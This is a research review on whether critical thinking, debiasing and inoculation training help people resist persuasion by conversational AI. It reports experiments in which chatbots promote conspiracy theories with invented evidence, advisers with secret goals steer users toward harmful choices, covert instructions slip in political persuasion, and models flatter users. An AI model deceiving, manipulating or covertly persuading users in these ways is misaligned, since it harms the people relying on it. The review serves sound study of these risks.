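# Does Training in Critical Thinking and Debiasing Help People Resist Persuasive AI?

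## What it means for training in thinking to transfer

Training in critical thinking and debiasing aims to make people better judges of claims, evidence and their own reasoning. It ranges from school lessons on weighing sources to computer games about biased judgement, and much of it predates today's chatbots. Those chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to produce text, and they can change people's opinions in conversation. Their arguments may be sound, but they may also be wrong, flatter the user or serve the purposes of whoever set up the system.

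A common proposal is that people can protect themselves with habits of thought that sceptics have taught for decades. In *How to Outsmart an AI*, a *Skeptic* magazine article, Zeller (2026) writes that the "familiar tools of skeptical thinking" may help people recognise and resist manipulation by AI, because the techniques are already known from human fraud. Fortune tellers, for example, could astonish customers with private details they had gathered by reading names off shop signs and listening in at the market, a trick that sceptics call hot reading. Modern scammers collect the same sort of detail from social media, and AI can automate the work, deal with enormous numbers of people at once and try another tactic when one fails. If the techniques are the same, someone who understands the old trick should have a head start on the new one. Whether people get that head start in practice is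 a question about transfer, which psychologists have argued about for more than a century.

### Transfer and distance

Transfer is the effect of training on tasks, topics or settings that the training did not cover. Schools have tended to assume that transfer will happen by itself, but research and everyday experience are both evidence against this. The Lookstein Center's *Teaching Transfer* calls this assumption the "Bo Peep" theory, after the nursery rhyme in which lost sheep will come home if they are left alone.

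Doubts about transfer go back to *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), by the American psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth. In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a printed page that contained both e and s until they were much faster, and were tested before and after on marking other words. In another, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess, for a thousand trials or more. Their guesses improved, but with one exception they improved less on unfamiliar shapes than on shapes like those they had practised. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task improves performance on another only where the tasks share "identical elements", and that even small differences between tasks reduce the benefit.

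The one exception was a person who had noticed a tendency to guess too low and had formed the habit of adding a little to the first impression. This habit applied to any shape, so it was an element that the old and new tasks shared. People who teach debiasing hope to produce this kind of habit.

Later writers turned the idea into a scale of distance. Near transfer is transfer to tasks that closely resemble the training, while far transfer is transfer to tasks that differ from it in content, setting, time or form. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) gives transfer from one school task to a highly similar one as an example of near transfer, and transfer from school subjects to life outside school as an example of far transfer. These labels did not settle the argument over whether training transfers. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002)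 quote one psychologist who wrote in 1998 that numerous studies had taught critical thinking in ways that carried over to new contexts, and another who wrote in 1993 that reviewers agreed almost unanimously that little transfer occurs. They argue that the two camps were comparing different things, since a task can be near to the training in one respect and far from it in another. They list nine such respects, six of which concern the context.

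Suppose a student has a lesson in March on confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. The class works through puzzles, and a week later the student passes a written test. In October the student asks a chatbot whether a herbal supplement that seems to be helping with sleep really works. The chatbot agrees that it does and gives four reasons.

| Dimension of context | The test in March | The conversation in October |
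|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Puzzles from a psychology course | Health |
| Physical setting | Classroom | Home |
| Time | One week after the lesson | Seven months after the lesson |
| Purpose | A mark | A decision about the student's own sleep |
| Social setting | Working alone, under a teacher's eye | An exchange with a system that answers back |
| Form | Choosing an option on paper | Typing questions and reading replies |

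The remaining three dimensions concern what the student carries over: whether the lesson taught a fixed procedure or a general principle, what change in performance the tester is looking for, and how much the student has to remember unprompted. The last is easy to overlook. A student who is asked which bias a story illustrates already knows that a bias is present, but nothing in the October conversation indicates this. *Transfer*, a review of the subject for the life sciences, distinguishes two ways learners fail here: some do not realise that what they learned applies to the new case, and others realise it but cannot use it. Both failures occur in ordinary schooling. Didau, who writes about teaching, notes that pupils may be able to use what they learned in a history classroom in the examination hall and still be unable to apply their skill with historical sources to a literary text.

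Barnett and Ceci concluded that a single figure for the size of far transfer would be misguided. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions and no tests under many of the conditions that matter. Debiasing research had much the same gap two decades later. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, screened 52 studies and found 12 that adequately examined whether the benefit lasted at least two weeks or reached other tasks and contexts. All 12 examined whether it lasted, but only one examined whether it reached other tasks and contexts. Repeating the same quiz after six months covers only the time row of the table.

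### Three kinds of training and how each should work

Debiasing training is instruction and practice meant to reduce a systematic error of judgement. People learn the pattern the error follows, practise spotting it in their own answers, and learn a step to correct it. For confirmation bias, the step is to ask what would count against the belief and then look for it. The student with the supplement could ask the chatbot for trials in which the supplement failed or, better, look for them elsewhere.

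*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) cites reviews from 1982 and 2009 which found that factual knowledge about biases does not reliably change how people behave. Persuasion poses its own difficulty, because debiasing addresses faults in a person's own reasoning, while a chatbot that presents only one side can mislead a student who reasons well, since the information was selected in a biased way before the student read it. Training students to correct their own one-sided searches helps here only if they see that a machine's search can be one-sided in the same way.

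Inoculation, by contrast, means warning people of a persuasion attempt and showing them a weakened, refuted version of it beforehand. William McGuire, the psychologist who developed the idea, studied beliefs that almost nobody attacks, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. People hold such beliefs confidently but have no practice defending them. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, compared such beliefs to a person raised in a germ-free environment, who looks healthy but succumbs to the first strong infection.

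The treatment has two parts, which *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion* calls threat and refutational preemption. Threat is a person's recognition that a position they hold is open to attack, which motivates them to defend it. Refutational preemption gives them a few objections, each with its answer. Together they should make people better at counterarguing, which means producing objections to a message, aloud or in thought, as they receive it. One way to create threat is a forewarning that a persuasion attempt is coming, but a forewarning alone leaves people to find their own answers. More threat does not always bring more resistance. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* describes threat as a threshold that a treatment has to reach, and as the feature that separates inoculation from literacy training.

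McGuire's 1961 experiment tested transfer. He gave 168 students at the University of Illinois short essays on four health beliefs and measured their agreement on a 15-point scale. Average agreement was 12.44 without an attack and 9.94 when students read an essay attacking the belief with no preparation. Among students who had first read refutations of the arguments in the attack, it was 12.16. When the attack used arguments that the refutations had not covered, agreement fell to 9.96, about the same as without preparation. Combining refutations with arguments supporting the belief gave more protection against new attacks, with agreement at about 11.25.

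Two earlier studies by McGuire, which left two days or a week between preparation and attack, had found that refutation alone did protect against new arguments. The 1961 experiment left no gap. McGuire guessed that people who have just discovered a weak spot in a belief need time to collect their own reasons for it, and that their motive to do so later fades. Banas and Rains's 2010 meta-analysis, which Komissarov cites, also reported protection against arguments that the treatment had not mentioned. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 Dutch students, who read the attack two to seven days after the preparation, and found the basic effect again. Inoculated students dropped 1.40 points on the 15-point scale, against 2.22 for students with no preparation and 2.40 for students who had read only supporting arguments.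 On one topic, the value of antibiotics, the inoculated and unprepared students did not differ reliably.

Applying this to a chatbot raises problems that McGuire partly foresaw. He warned against extending his results to contested beliefs, to arguments from friends and from authorities who are present in person, or to messages people choose to receive, and the student chose to open the conversation. The treatment also protects whatever belief a person holds, and the student's belief in the supplement may be false. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* lists this among the limits of the classic theory, which presupposes that people start from accurate beliefs. Partly for that reason, researchers turned to teaching techniques common in misleading messages, such as the fake expert or the false choice between two options. Prebunking, the application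 of inoculation to misinformation through games, videos, articles or chatbots, often takes this form. The same technique can appear in any subject, so it provides the identical element that is missing when people learn to refute only one particular argument.

Komissarov proposes inoculating people against AI's faults by letting them encounter those faults in a course. One such fault is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong. He presents the proposal as untested and points out that the parallel with propaganda is weaker here, because a sycophantic chatbot has no hostile author whose tricks one could expose. It agrees because it was trained to produce answers that users approve of. The supplement conversation may contain no recognisable trick.

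Critical thinking instruction is the most general of these approaches. It teaches students to judge any claim by asking who is making it, what evidence supports it, whether the conclusion follows and what else could explain the facts. In the supplement example, the student would ask whether sleep might have improved anyway and whether anyone had compared people who took the supplement with people who did not. The approach is attractive because the same questions apply to a newspaper article, an advertisement and a chatbot's reply. But on the identical-elements view, these cases share only the habit of asking. The knowledge needed to judge the answers, such as what a decent sleep trial looks like, is specific to the topic. A chatbot can also give a fluent answer to each question, and a student who accepts these as settling the matter has asked the questions without judging the replies.

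### Knowing, recognising, distrusting and resisting

Zeller mentions recognising and resisting manipulation together, but researchers have to measure them separately. They are two of four possible results of training, which can produce any one without the others.

After training, a person may know about a tactic, which a quiz can test, for example by asking for a definition of confirmation bias. They may recognise the tactic when asked, as when a researcher shows them a message and asks how manipulative it is. They may trust the source less and rate the chatbot as less credible. Finally, they may be less influenced. To establish that, researchers need to measure the persuasion effect, which is the change in belief, attitude or choice that a message or conversation causes compared with a control group, and show that it is smaller among people who had the training.

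The first three are easier to measure, but Fransen and colleagues argue that they are not safe substitutes for the fourth. They write that lessons in manipulation techniques are usually judged by whether people rate misleading items as less reliable, but that someone who knows an item is misleading may still come away with altered beliefs. In McGuire's data, measuring agreement only straight after reading would also have misled an evaluator, because the essays that offered only supporting arguments raised agreement the most, to 13.48, but gave the least protection overall when the attack came.

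People's impressions of what they have learned are no better as a substitute. Little and Bjork (2026), in *A Special Issue Introduction*, describe an experiment in which people learned to recognize painters' styles. Most participants learned more when different artists' pictures were mixed, but most believed they had learned more when each artist's pictures came in one block. A trainee who reports feeling ready for manipulative AI may be making a similar mistake.

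### Why rejecting more is not the same as judging better

Even if training really does reduce AI's influence on people, it may not have helped them, because some influence is good. Zeller allows that there is usually nothing wrong with changing one's mind in response to a good argument, and gives the example of an AI that talks someone out of clicking a suspicious link. Training should improve discernment, the ability to tell reliable messages from unreliable ones, rather than make people more distrustful of all messages.

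An invented example shows the difference. Three groups each judge 100 messages, 50 true and 50 false. Discernment here is the percentage of true messages a group accepts minus the percentage of false messages it accepts.

| Group | False messages rejected | True messages rejected | Correct judgements | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 65 of 100 | 80 − 50 = 30 points |
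| Course A | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 65 of 100 | 60 − 30 = 30 points |
| Course B | 35 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 75 of 100 | 80 − 30 = 50 points |

If the researchers had shown only false messages, both courses would have looked equally good, because each raised the rejection rate from 50 to 70 per cent. But people who took Course A rejected ten more true messages as well as ten more false ones. They became more suspicious but no better at telling true messages from false ones. Someone who rejected every message would catch all 50 false ones and still have a discernment score of zero.

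How much harm the extra suspicion does depends on how many of the messages are true. If 90 of the 100 were true, the untrained group would judge 77 correctly at the same rates, and the Course A group only 61. The extra suspicion can still be worthwhile in settings such as email fraud, where believing one false message can do more damage than ignoring several genuine ones. Accepting it is a decision about how cautious to be, and a warning sign in the office might make people as cautious as a course would.

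The same arithmetic applies to conversations. If trained people are less persuaded by a chatbot that argues for something false, they may have recognized the flaws in its argument, or they may have become harder to persuade of anything. To find out which, researchers also have to include a chatbot that argues for something true, and check whether it still persuades the trained group.

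## How conversational AI changes minds, and who resists

Training that protects people from persuasive AI has to work during a typed conversation of perhaps ten or fifteen minutes, with an AI that replies at once and can always make another point. How hard that is depends on how much AI changes people's minds, and how it does so.

### AI against practised persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The persuader was either an AI or a human, and participants were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something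 non-political.

The researchers tried to help the human persuaders do well. The best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000, and the debaters chose which issues everyone would argue about.

| Human persuaders | Background and preparation | Average shift compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Crowd workers with no preparation | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Median of about 10,000 career conversations; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
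| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in major international competitions; about eight paid hours of research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, coached | About eight further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |

AI shifted participants' views by about 13 points, 4.1 to 8.2 points more than humans did, depending on the group. Among participants who initially opposed the stance, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of humans.

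In the fourth experiment, people talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Coaching did little to make the debaters more persuasive. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation but became only 1.0 point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance.

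The experts in these experiments did the persuading. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether debaters or canvassers are themselves easy to persuade, so their results are not evidence that skill in argument fails to protect people. The coaching also taught persuasion, so its failure is only weak evidence about whether training can help people resist.

Most of the influence had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

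### Speed, quantity and accuracy

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent about 95 seconds on each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a version of the AI to human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (the estimated difference was 0.0 points, give or take 1.7).

The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, while the AI at full speed made about 37. On 100-point scales, participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only about 7 points lower for how well they felt understood. Across the human and AI groups together, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive impact, and the number of accurate claims for 75 per cent.

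Slowing the AI changed the length and speed of its messages and the number of claims together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the claims themselves. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular listener. People may also treat the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. The researchers themselves suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to think of objections.

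An earlier and larger project also suggested that information is the main way conversational AI persuades people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 LLMs on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Conversation moved people 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message from the same model did. The researchers also told the models to use one of eight strategies. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than that plain instruction.

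Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common worry about AI, added less than half a point on average. Training models to persuade could add more. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

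The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78 to 62 per cent when the model was told to concentrate on facts. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because one model that was told to fabricate information made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

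Participants were poor at noticing the errors. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

Training people to spot rhetorical tricks may not help them resist an AI that persuades with a large number of relevant claims, because the AI may use none of the tricks they were taught. People also cannot check every claim during the conversation, since 37 claims in 14 minutes leave about 23 seconds for each. It might be more realistic to check only the two or three claims on which the conclusion depends, using another source, but these experiments did not teach people to do that.

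### When the conclusion is false

A good way to test whether people need protection is to have the same AI argue for true and for false conclusions, since moving people 13 points towards a stance on government policy is not obviously harmful. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued either for or against it. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

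In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between these shifts could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced much the same results. These figures compare each person's belief before and after the conversation, because earlier work using the same method had found almost no change in people who chatted about an unrelated topic.

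People's ratings of the AI were a poor guide to whether it was misleading them. In the first two experiments, participants said the AI that promoted the conspiracy made stronger arguments and gave more new information than the AI that argued against it. But across all the conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, including those from later experiments, participants rated the AI that argued against the conspiracy more highly.

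The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of participants who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent who heard the case for it. In the fourth, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after talking to the AI. The case against the theory made them much less willing to share posts supporting it, while the case for it had little effect on what they would share.

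Correction also worked. The researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately and addressed the exact claims each person had heard, which is unlikely to happen when a chatbot misleads people at home.

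Instructing the model to be truthful gave users some protection without requiring anything of them. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for the conspiracy then raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 in the second experiment, while arguing against it remained about as effective as before. In roughly 15 per cent of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to do so and often argued against it instead. In the rest, it could still raise belief by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context, a practice known as paltering, so someone who checked each claim separately would find little wrong.

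The newer models in the fourth experiment were allowed to invent evidence, and their built-in safeguards varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracy by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the conspiracy, and belief fell by 14 points. Users cannot easily tell which kind of system they are talking to.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well an AI could persuade people of both right and wrong answers. Participants took a ten-question quiz in which the most accurate won a bonus. An AI, or a human who was also competing for a bonus, tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. One question asked which civilisation had no written language, the Incan or the "Shiamesh", an invented people.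 Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than the humans in both directions, and when it argued for wrong answers, the quiz takers' accuracy and earnings fell. This happened even though the researchers had told everyone that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful". The warning may have reduced the damage, but the study had no unwarned group for comparison.

### Why people argue back less

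Inoculation relies on counterarguing, and critical thinking lessons also expect people to raise objections. People seem less inclined to object when they believe they are talking to a machine. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), all participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with an LLM that argued against whatever view they held. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed it was an AI disagreed less openly, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own view and changed their minds more.

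Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone else's mind but don't expect to change an AI's. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many described its position as hard-coded. The follow-up experiments fit this explanation. Participants argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded or gave them the goal of persuading it. Tomaino also reports that the AI lost its advantage when participants read a message they could not reply to.

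Teaching people to counterargue is therefore not enough, because they also have to want to do it. A student could learn good objections in a course and never try them on a chatbot. Classroom debates may not make students more willing to argue with a chatbot, because people already argue readily with opponents like their fellow students.

The experiments also suggest that simply telling people to try to change the AI's mind could help them resist persuasion. But arguing strengthens whatever opinion a person started with, so this would probably make people more resistant to good arguments too. The experiments used questions such as when to exercise, which have no single right answer, so they cannot show whether people who argue more also judge better.

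Other studies give mixed evidence on whether it matters that people know they are talking to an AI. In a debating experiment covered by the magazine Reason, participants who believed their opponent was an AI moved closer to its view than those who believed it was human. But they had formed these beliefs themselves, so something about the debate could have influenced both the belief and the change of mind. In research described in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, the conversations reduced belief whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI. Reduced counterarguing is also unlikely to be the main reason AI beat the debaters, because nobody told those participants who they were talking to, and slowing the AI down removed its lead.

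### Advice with a hidden aim

When an AI argues openly, people can dispute its position. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when it poses as an adviser instead. The researchers gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful purchase, for example, was cheap at first but required a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget.

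Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser for at least ten turns. One group had a neutral adviser. The second group's adviser had a secret goal of steering them towards a particular harmful option, and the third group's had the same goal plus a list of established manipulation tactics.

In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases with the adviser that had a hidden motive, 41.5 per cent with the one that also had the list, and 12.8 per cent with the neutral one. For purchases, people made harmful switches in about 60 per cent of cases with the two manipulative advisers. The paper gives the neutral adviser's rate as 28.3 per cent in its results and 35.8 per cent in its abstract, both well below the rate for the manipulative advisers.

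Most participants (76 to 87 per cent) found the manipulative advisers helpful. Some noticed that something was wrong, although nobody had asked them about hidden motives. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9 per cent of those whose adviser had the list of tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2 per cent of those whose adviser had only the secret goal. Yet the two groups switched to harmful options about equally often. The sample was small and the decisions were imaginary, but the group that recognised manipulation more often did not resist it more. This is also a reason for caution about lessons built around a list of tactics, since the adviser without the list did about as much harm and attracted less suspicion.

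### Influence outside the laboratory

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to talk to an AI instructed to influence them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), an Oxford academic who studies AI's effects on society, accepts that the effects are real but doubts that they will matter as much outside the laboratory. Simon argues that being persuasive is easy compared with getting people's attention and then changing views they have already formed. In an experiment reported by Scientific American, for example, an AI argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with more than 2,000 US adults and moved their preferences by only a couple of points out of 100, though even that was more than one would expect from a video advertisement.

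Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the sceptics' case directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

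Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the single open conversation. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 21 percentage points with the open conversation and by 1 point with covert persuasion, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40 per cent of users never encountered the subject. When the chatbot did raise it, the relevant sentences had a median total of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. More exposure did not seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. People whose earlier use had suggested many chances to raise the subject heard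 the argument more than twice as often as those with few, but their attitudes moved no further.

Without any training, users were also slightly more likely to say the covert chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues point out that a company could go further than their restrained instruction, for example by training a model to be more persuasive, though they expect that arguing more often or more forcefully would also be easier to detect.

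Training may therefore have little influence to remove when a chatbot slips politics into conversations about other things. The result is less reassuring about questions users raise themselves, because someone who asks a chatbot which fitness tracker to buy, or whether a supplement works, has already given it the attention that Simon considers so hard to get.

### Who is harder to move

Some people change their beliefs much less than others. Costello and colleagues measured the gap in belief between hearing the case for a conspiracy theory and hearing the case against it. They estimated a gap of 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable. If the least movable people share some teachable quality, a course could try to teach it.

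Researchers have looked for such qualities in several of these experiments. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked to LLMs repeatedly and tended to stay close to their initial opinions. Both the people and the LLMs used fallacious reasoning in about one in six contributions.

| Trait | What researchers found |
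|---|---|
| Trust in AI | Costello and colleagues: people with more trust moved further, whether the AI argued for or against the conspiracy. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*: more trust went with more persuasion. Sabour and colleagues: a weak link to harmful purchases |
| Use of AI | Costello and colleagues: frequent users moved less. Velez and colleagues: the heaviest users of their chatbot moved more |
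| Education | Costello and colleagues: more educated people moved slightly less |
| Enjoyment of effortful thinking | *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*: people who enjoy it more were easier to persuade |
| Knowledge of the issue | Hackenburg and colleagues: AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed people and 7.0 among less-informed people |
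| Self-esteem | Sabour and colleagues: people with lower self-esteem made more harmful purchase decisions |

Trust in AI is the most consistent predictor of who is persuaded, but it is unclear whether a course should try to reduce it. In the conspiracy experiments, people who distrusted AI were harder to mislead and also harder to talk out of a false theory. Similarly, students in the imaginary Course A rejected more claims, both true and false, without getting better at telling them apart.

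Even if schooling caused the entire estimated 1.6-point difference in swing, its effect would be small, since the least movable quarter of participants still moved by more than ten times that. Education also goes together with income, age and general knowledge, any of which could produce such a difference. Knowledge of the issue may well protect people, but it is specific to the topic and so unlikely to help with others.

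Findings about how often people use chatbots are harder to interpret. Frequent users may resist persuasion because they have seen chatbots make mistakes or because the novelty has worn off, and a course could reproduce only the first of these. AI literacy means knowing how AI systems work and fail, and being able to judge their output. People can use a chatbot every day without knowing how it works, so these results are only indirect evidence about AI literacy.

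The result for people who enjoy thinking runs against the usual hope for critical thinking lessons. This may be because they pay more attention to arguments, and AI supplies many. The finding does not show that reasoning skill makes people vulnerable, since people who enjoy thinking are not necessarily good at it. But a lesson that encouraged students to engage closely with everything a chatbot told them, without giving them a way to check it, could conceivably make them easier to persuade.

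Even if a trait makes people resist persuasion, it may take years to acquire, and a short course may not be able to change it. Only experiments that randomly assign people to training can show whether the training helps.

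## Debiasing games tested with a disguised business case

Early attempts to train people out of biased judgement had little success, according to Baruch Fischhoff's 1982 review, and later reviews were hardly more encouraging. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) summarises this research as showing that training reliably improved reasoning in the subject it covered, but that the benefit often failed to carry over to new problems unless the training was extensive or people knew they were being tested.

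*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) describes the same limits in experts. Weather forecasters judge the chance of rain well but are overconfident about general knowledge, and philosophers trained in logic are as inconsistent about moral dilemmas as other academics.

Daniel Kahneman, who formalised the idea of cognitive bias with Amos Tversky in 1972, gave a reason for these failures in a 2018 interview quoted in *Rewiring decision-making* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024). He said that very long training might teach people to reason carefully when something prompts them, but "the world doesn't provide cues", and most people forget the rules in the heat of an argument. The student who asked a chatbot about a sleep supplement had no cue to reason carefully.

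Training in statistics was the main exception. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett reported in 1986 that it improved people's thinking about everyday problems. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes how social science students improved more in statistical reasoning between their first and last years of college than students of the humanities or natural sciences did. For example, they became more aware that large samples are more reliable than small ones. Students choose their own degrees, but the difference suggests that the courses contributed.

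Recent work suggests the same. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 397 students, some in a semester-long critical thinking class and the rest in other philosophy classes. The critical thinking class taught simple rules, such as not inferring a cause from a correlation alone and ignoring money one cannot get back. Students first committed to each rule in an easy case, such as someone who blames acne on yesterday's chocolate bar. For the rest of the semester they worked on harder cases, mixed with problems that called for other rules, so they had to recognise for themselves when a rule applied.

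Four of the five biases fell by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and the benefit lasted at least 16 months on questions the students had not seen before. The exception was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. Bishop and colleagues did not assign students to classes at random, and their follow-up was another survey of reasoning problems, so students had a cue they would not get in everyday life. A semester is also far more training than most adults will ever get, whereas the debiasing games took about an hour.

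### What the players did

In 2005 a report to the US president concluded that intelligence analysts had dismissed evidence that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction because it did not fit their existing beliefs. The intelligence services' research agency, IARPA, later funded training against six biases it considered dangerous to analysts' work. This training included two detective games and two half-hour videos covering the same biases.

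In *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player searches for a missing neighbour who is caught up in a fraud by her employer, a pharmaceutical company. In each of the game's three levels, the player has to make judgements from limited evidence, and the designers set up eight of these judgements to tempt the player into confirmation bias.

A review follows each level. Experts define the biases, explain how to reduce them and give examples from professional life, including the Iraq assessment. Players rate how biased they were, then the game shows them how biased their decisions actually were and how they could have avoided the mistake. They finish with practice problems and get immediate feedback on their answers.

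In one problem, a cake turns out well although the baker has replaced three usual ingredients with margarine, honey and brown wheat flour. To find out whether the honey made the difference, players learn to leave it out, keep the other two substitutes and see whether the cake is still good. The more tempting test is to bake another cake with honey. In another problem, players learn to check whether someone is an extravert by asking questions that would reveal an introvert. A third uses abstract rules of the form "if P, then Q", where the useful evidence is a P without a Q. The solution to all three is to look for whatever would prove the idea wrong. Seeing it in such different forms might help players recognise it elsewhere.

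The second game, *Missing: The Final Secret*, deals with three other biases. Its questions include whether a falling share price is more likely to rise or fall the next day, and which of two kinds of fish is more common in a lake, given a small catch and a large one (Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2020, *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*). Players who gave biased answers in practice got more questions, up to a total of 16.

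The videos also explained the biases, acted them out and suggested remedies, but gave viewers no practice and no feedback.

### Results in the laboratory

Morewedge and colleagues ran one experiment for each game. They recruited people in Pittsburgh, tested them for bias, randomly assigned them to the game or the video, and tested them again immediately afterwards. In the first experiment, 243 participants completed this session, and 196 of them took an online test eight weeks later. In the second, 238 completed the session, and 192 of them took the online test after 12 weeks.

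The table gives the reduction in bias as an effect size, where about 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Bias | Game: at once | Game: follow-up | Video: at once | Video: follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (8 weeks)** | | | | |
| Blind spot: thinking oneself less biased than others | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
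| Attribution error: explaining behaviour by character and neglecting circumstances | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| **Second experiment (12 weeks)** | | | | |
| Anchoring: giving too much weight to the first figure one sees | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection: assuming that others think and feel as one does oneself | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
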